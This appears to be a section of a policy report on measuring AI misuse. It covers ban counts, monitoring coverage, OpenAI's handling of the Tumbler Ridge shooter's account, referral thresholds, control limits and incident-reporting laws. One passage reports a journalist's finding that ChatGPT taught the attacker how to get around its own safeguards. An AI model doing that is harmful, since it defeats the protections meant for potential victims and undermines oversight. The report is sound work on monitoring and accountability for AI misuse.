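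A company needs outside data to tell whether misuse has fallen or moved elsewhere. If several developers shared figures for the same kind of misuse, a fall at one and a rise at the others would suggest that it had moved. These figures would still not cover people who had switched to a downloaded model, so the number of victims is needed too.

Monitoring can decrease by accident, as when a setting kept Anthropic's contractor traffic out of review. A similar fault affecting customers would lower the count even if their behaviour stayed the same. A developer can check for this fairly easily by recording the share of traffic its detectors scanned and the number of flags its staff reviewed. Anthropic published neither figure with its ban totals when they fell from 1.1 million to 690,000 in early 2025, so outsiders still can't tell whether misuse also fell.

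## Setting limits and deciding who must be told

Measuring misuse well protects nobody until someone has decided which value calls for action and who must act. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025 over a single ChatGPT account.

### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system flagged the account, and staff then considered whether its owner had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not notify the authorities, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was its threshold for a referral.

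On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI discovered only after the police named her that she had used a second account, which its system for recognising returning offenders had missed. Anyone judging by the total number of bans would have seen the June decision as another success.

Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the attack. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that the police had already dealt with her several times and had apprehended her more than once under the Mental Health Act. Her chats might have changed their assessment, or the police might simply have added them to her file.

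British Columbia takes the first view. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September 2026, alleging that the company's review team recommended telling the police and that its leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Other lawsuits allege that the global affairs team blocked the alert, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of earlier claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. No court has yet tested the allegations.

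The province also says that OpenAI refused to hand over the chat history. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reports that some of it has since come out through an American journalist, who found that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its own safeguards. If so, a record of this case should include what the model contributed as well as what the user revealed.

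### More referrals without more danger

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. OpenAI may now refer a user who hasn't mentioned a target, a method or a date. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

Work on those criteria began several months before the letter, and so before the shooting. O'Leary didn't say when the looser criteria took effect or whether anyone had applied them to accounts OpenAI had already banned. A developer that lowers a threshold for grave harm should review the cases that fell just short of the old one. If OpenAI's new criteria were in force by January, such a review might have brought this account up again.

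Lowering the threshold for referral also raises the number of referrals, even if users are no more dangerous than before. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 accounts for violence every quarter and refers the 50 that look most dangerous to the police. Four of those belong to people preparing an attack. The developer then loosens its criteria and refers 200 accounts, five of which belong to people preparing an attack. Referrals have quadrupled, but the developer has reported only one more attacker, along with 149 more people who weren't planning anything.

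This is why OpenAI's first published figure is hard to interpret. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier quarter for comparison and no number of arrests, and did not separate threats against particular people from broader plots. The total could reflect more violent users, looser criteria, better detectors or more users overall.

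OpenAI offered two news stories as evidence that referrals work. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August, so they must have arrested him around 20 June. The referral therefore came before the quarter that the figure covers. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. An arrest shows that the police took a referral seriously, but a conviction or the discovery of a weapon would be stronger evidence that referrals work.

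OpenAI's next figures may not be comparable either. The company plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but ChatGPT is gaining the ability to end chats in which someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause accounts after several chats end this way (Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*). Some users whom the company would once have banned or referred may stop at that stage. The report will be much more useful if it counts ended chats, pauses, bans and referrals separately and states which version of the criteria applied to each.

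### Objections to telling the police more often

Critics of a lower threshold worry about the 149 people in the example. OpenAI has pointed to the risk that police will investigate people who may have broken no law. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article that favours a reporting statute, accepts that a police visit can startle someone and escalate into serious harm. It proposes that experts screen cases first. It also concedes that a statute might not settle cases like Tumbler Ridge, where a credible threat of imminent harm is not necessarily clear.

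Privacy is the other main objection. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, prefers that companies disclose more about how they handle such cases rather than report more users. People who tell a chatbot about violent thoughts may also be looking for help, and some may stop telling it if they expect a visit from the police. That would reduce the number of flags, but the danger would be the same or greater.

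The law professor Robert Diab opposes imposing duties on companies without the guidance they would need to follow them. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, he suggests that the real failure may have been in mental health and crisis care. That is plausible given how often the police had met the attacker, but it doesn't settle what OpenAI should have done with information that only it had.

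These objections apply most strongly to an automatic rule that sends every flagged chat to the police, and much less to a rule that has a senior person decide every serious case within a day. A developer can set a low threshold for internal review and a higher one for calling the police, and it should publish how many cases meet each.

### A single case as the trigger

For harms such as mass killing or biological weapons, a single case should be enough to trigger action. Suppose a developer confirms about two serious plots a year, or 0.5 a quarter. If it acts only when a quarter brings two or more, it will ignore any plot that is the only one in its quarter. About 9% of quarters would also reach that limit by chance, even if the underlying danger never changed. A percentage limit is no better, since going from one case to two is a rise of 100%.

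The trigger also has to apply before the threat is confirmed, because by then it may be too late. The developer could use it whenever a reviewer believes that someone may seriously intend to kill, even if the target and date are unknown. If 30 accounts a month meet that test and two investigators each spend three hours on every account, the work takes 180 hours a month, slightly more than one full-time job. A looser test that brings in 300 accounts would take 1,800 hours, or about 11 jobs. A developer that can't staff the looser test will build up a queue, and the trigger is of little use if cases wait three weeks.

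Each case needs a deadline, a named person who decides and a written reason for the decision. Nobody responsible for the company's publicity or growth should make the final decision. The record should keep the reviewers' recommendation separate from that decision. British Columbia's central allegation is that managers overruled the people who had read the chats. A developer with such records could quickly show whether that had happened and count how often it happens.

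The team should keep a case open after a ban, and search for linked accounts at the time of the ban and again some weeks later. The Tumbler Ridge attacker came back through a second account.

### A control limit for common harms

Fraud is too common for every case to set off an alarm, so the developer needs to know whether the rate has risen by more than its normal variation. Factories have long used control charts to detect such changes, with limits set three standard deviations above and below the average from a stable period.

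Suppose a developer has 20 million active accounts and confirms an average of 200 fraudulent actors a quarter, or ten per million. (Actors are the better unit here, for the reasons given under "Deciding what to count".) If cases arise independently, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average:

upper limit = 200 + 3 × √200 ≈ 242, or 12.1 per million

lower limit = 200 − 3 × √200 ≈ 158, or 7.9 per million

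A quarter with 225 cases is within the normal range, although it could be reported as a 12.5% rise. A quarter with 260 cases warrants investigation, unless the service has grown to 26 million accounts. In that case the expected number is also 260 and the upper limit is about 308, so the count is not unusual.

Fraud is more clustered than this formula assumes, because one scam centre can bring in dozens of people at once. If the standard deviation across past quarters was 25 instead of 14, the upper limit should be 275. Using the formula anyway would produce regular false alarms, which staff would learn to ignore.

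When an indicator crosses its upper limit, the developer should first check whether detection improved, using the tests in "Telling rising misuse from better detection". It shouldn't wait for the answer before dealing with the fraudsters it has found. The lower limit matters too, because a sudden fall may mean the detectors have stopped working.

### An alarm for lost coverage

A control limit will miss many detection failures. Suppose the same developer scans 100 million conversations a day, and a wrong setting stops the scanning of a business product that accounts for 6 million of them. If fraud is as common there as elsewhere, the quarterly count falls from 200 to about 188, which is well above the lower limit of 158, so the chart would look normal for as long as the fault lasted.

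The share of eligible conversations that the detectors scan has fallen from 100% to 94%. An alarm set to go off below 98% would catch the drop the same day. Anthropic left contractor traffic out of logging and review for eleven months, the kind of fault this alarm is meant to catch.

The limit has to apply to each product and type of customer separately, because a channel that carries 0.5% of traffic could go completely unmonitored while total coverage stayed at 99.5%. The number of flags is a second check. If a channel normally produces 40 flags a day and then produces none, its detector has almost certainly failed. If it normally produces three, it will produce none by chance about one day in 20, so the team should wait for two or three days in a row without flags before concluding that the detector has failed.

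A developer that scans everything can still fail to recognise misuse. It should therefore set a second limit, based on the share of planted test accounts it catches, a method described under "Estimating the misuse that goes undetected". For instance, it could investigate if that share fell from 60% to below 50%.

### Why a cap on bans rewards looking less

If a regulator responds to a rising ban total by capping it, a developer can comply by detecting less misuse. Suppose 2,000 accounts are misusing a model and the developer finds and bans 60% of them, or 1,200. To meet a cap of 1,000, it could try to deter more than 300 offenders, which is slow and uncertain, or cut its review team until it finds only 50%. Cutting the team would reduce bans to 1,000 but raise the number of undetected offenders from 800 to 1,000.

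This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. A manager who must choose between funding a new detector and staying under the limit will find reasons to delay the detector. A minimum number of bans would distort the work in the other direction, since the easiest accounts to close are often the least dangerous. Amazon's million retracted reports show how large a count can grow when a company's threshold includes almost anything.

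Hospitals have more experience with this problem. *Trends in Healthcare Incident Reporting and Relationship to Safety and Quality Data in Acute Hospitals* (Hutchinson, Young, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) found that English hospitals where staff reported safety incidents at higher rates tended to have better staff-survey results on safety culture and better risk-management ratings. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns, Bouras and colleagues, 2015) later examined almost 5.9 million reports and found that hospitals with more reports had fewer negligence claims per bed.

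Neither study found a link between reporting rates and deaths, so a low count is a poor reason to praise a hospital, and a high count doesn't prove that it is safe.

Aviation shows that the way reporters are treated affects how much they report. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report their own errors without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). An increase that large must mostly reflect a greater willingness to report, rather than more errors. In the United States, a pilot who breaks a rule by accident can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA.

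The comparison with AI is imperfect, because hospital reports usually concern mistakes by the hospital's own staff, whereas bans concern hostile outsiders. A wave of attacks can raise a developer's ban count, and hospitals have no equivalent. But developers, like hospitals, decide whether to look for problems and report them, and incentives affect that decision. A regulator could be more lenient about misuse that a developer finds and promptly reports than about misuse that victims or journalists find first. It shouldn't be lenient with a company that finds a grave threat and does nothing about it.

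### Misuse evidence in company safety frameworks

The largest developers publish frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. Under these frameworks, developers decide mainly by testing what a model can do, and later use records of real misuse as evidence about whether the safeguards work.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It lists several kinds of evidence that a model resists misuse, including how common jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) were in earlier deployments, based on monitoring and reports. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company makes a case that a model's safeguards are adequate and may consider the history of related incidents, among other factors.

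Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came closest to including a key risk indicator in its 2025 versions. For models that needed its stronger safeguards, Anthropic had to specify in advance what evidence would show that risk remained within the accepted range, and then review the system's performance regularly. A rewrite in February 2026 introduced risk reports every three to six months. Misuse records suit regular reports because readers can compare each edition with the previous one and more easily notice a gap or a change of unit.

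None of these versions sets a number of misuse cases at which the company must act, so much is left to judgement. That judgement covers only extreme cases. A shooting with eight victims is far below the scale of harm in OpenAI's framework, so the company handles such cases under its usage policies and referral criteria.

### What the law requires developers to report

Three sets of rules require the developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's definitions closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets deadlines for the companies that have signed it.

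| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline | Whom it must tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or the police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
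| RAISE Act | Much the same incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code of Practice | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | Two days for critical infrastructure, five for cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for most others | The European Commission's AI Office |

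California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes nearly all the misuse in disruption reports. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Romance scams, influence operations and data thefts directed by a person don't qualify. The number of victims at Tumbler Ridge was also too low to meet the definition.

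The European definition is much wider, because one death can be enough to meet it. If a similar attack took place in the EU, the developer would have to consider whether its model had directly or indirectly led to the deaths. If it reasonably suspected so, it would have to report the incident within ten days of learning that the model was involved. Ordinary phishing and fraud usually wouldn't meet the definition, nor would a harmful request that the model refused.

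None of the three would have required OpenAI to call the police in June 2025. They deal mainly with harm that has already happened, so the resulting reports will also be lagging indicators. Even California's 24-hour rule applies only once something counts as a critical safety incident.

Other laws fill part of the gap. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they know of it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that has yet to happen. It is unclear how far that duty applies to private conversations with a chatbot. Canada's government threatened a new law after the shooting, and BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reported that experts urged caution.

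A developer can't use the legal definitions as its own limits. If it recorded only what SB 53 requires, it could go years without recording anything while fraud and hacking multiplied. It would do better to record all confirmed misuse, with a field for which authorities must be told about each case and by when.

### A filled-in indicator sheet

The sheet below covers one indicator of each type, using the invented figures from the examples above. The developer should set the limits before the quarter begins and record any later changes.

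| Field | Threat of grave violence | Fraud rate | Detection coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | An account whose owner, in a reviewer's view, may seriously intend to kill, even without a stated target or date | Confirmed actors using the model for fraud, per million active accounts covered | Share of eligible conversations that detectors scanned, for each product and customer type |
| Source | Detector flags, user reports and outside tips | Case records, with linked accounts merged | System logs and planted test accounts |
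| Owner | Head of investigations, with no role in publicity or growth | Head of the risk team | Head of detection engineering, with checks by internal audit |
| Frequency | Continuous | Quarterly, with a monthly preview | Daily for scanning, quarterly for test accounts |
| Limit | One case | Above 12.1 or below 7.9 per million, at 20 million accounts | Below 98% scanned in any channel, or below 50% of test accounts caught |
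| Known bias | Misses people who never mention their plans, and rises when the criteria loosen | Rises when detection improves, and recent cases arrive late | Full scanning can hide a detector that no longer recognises new methods |
| Action | Senior decision on a police referral within 24 hours, a search for linked accounts, and a written reason if the decision overrules the reviewer | Check for changes in detection within two weeks, then add safeguards if the rise is real | Repair the fault, rescan the missed conversations if the text still exists, and mark the affected period in every misuse chart |
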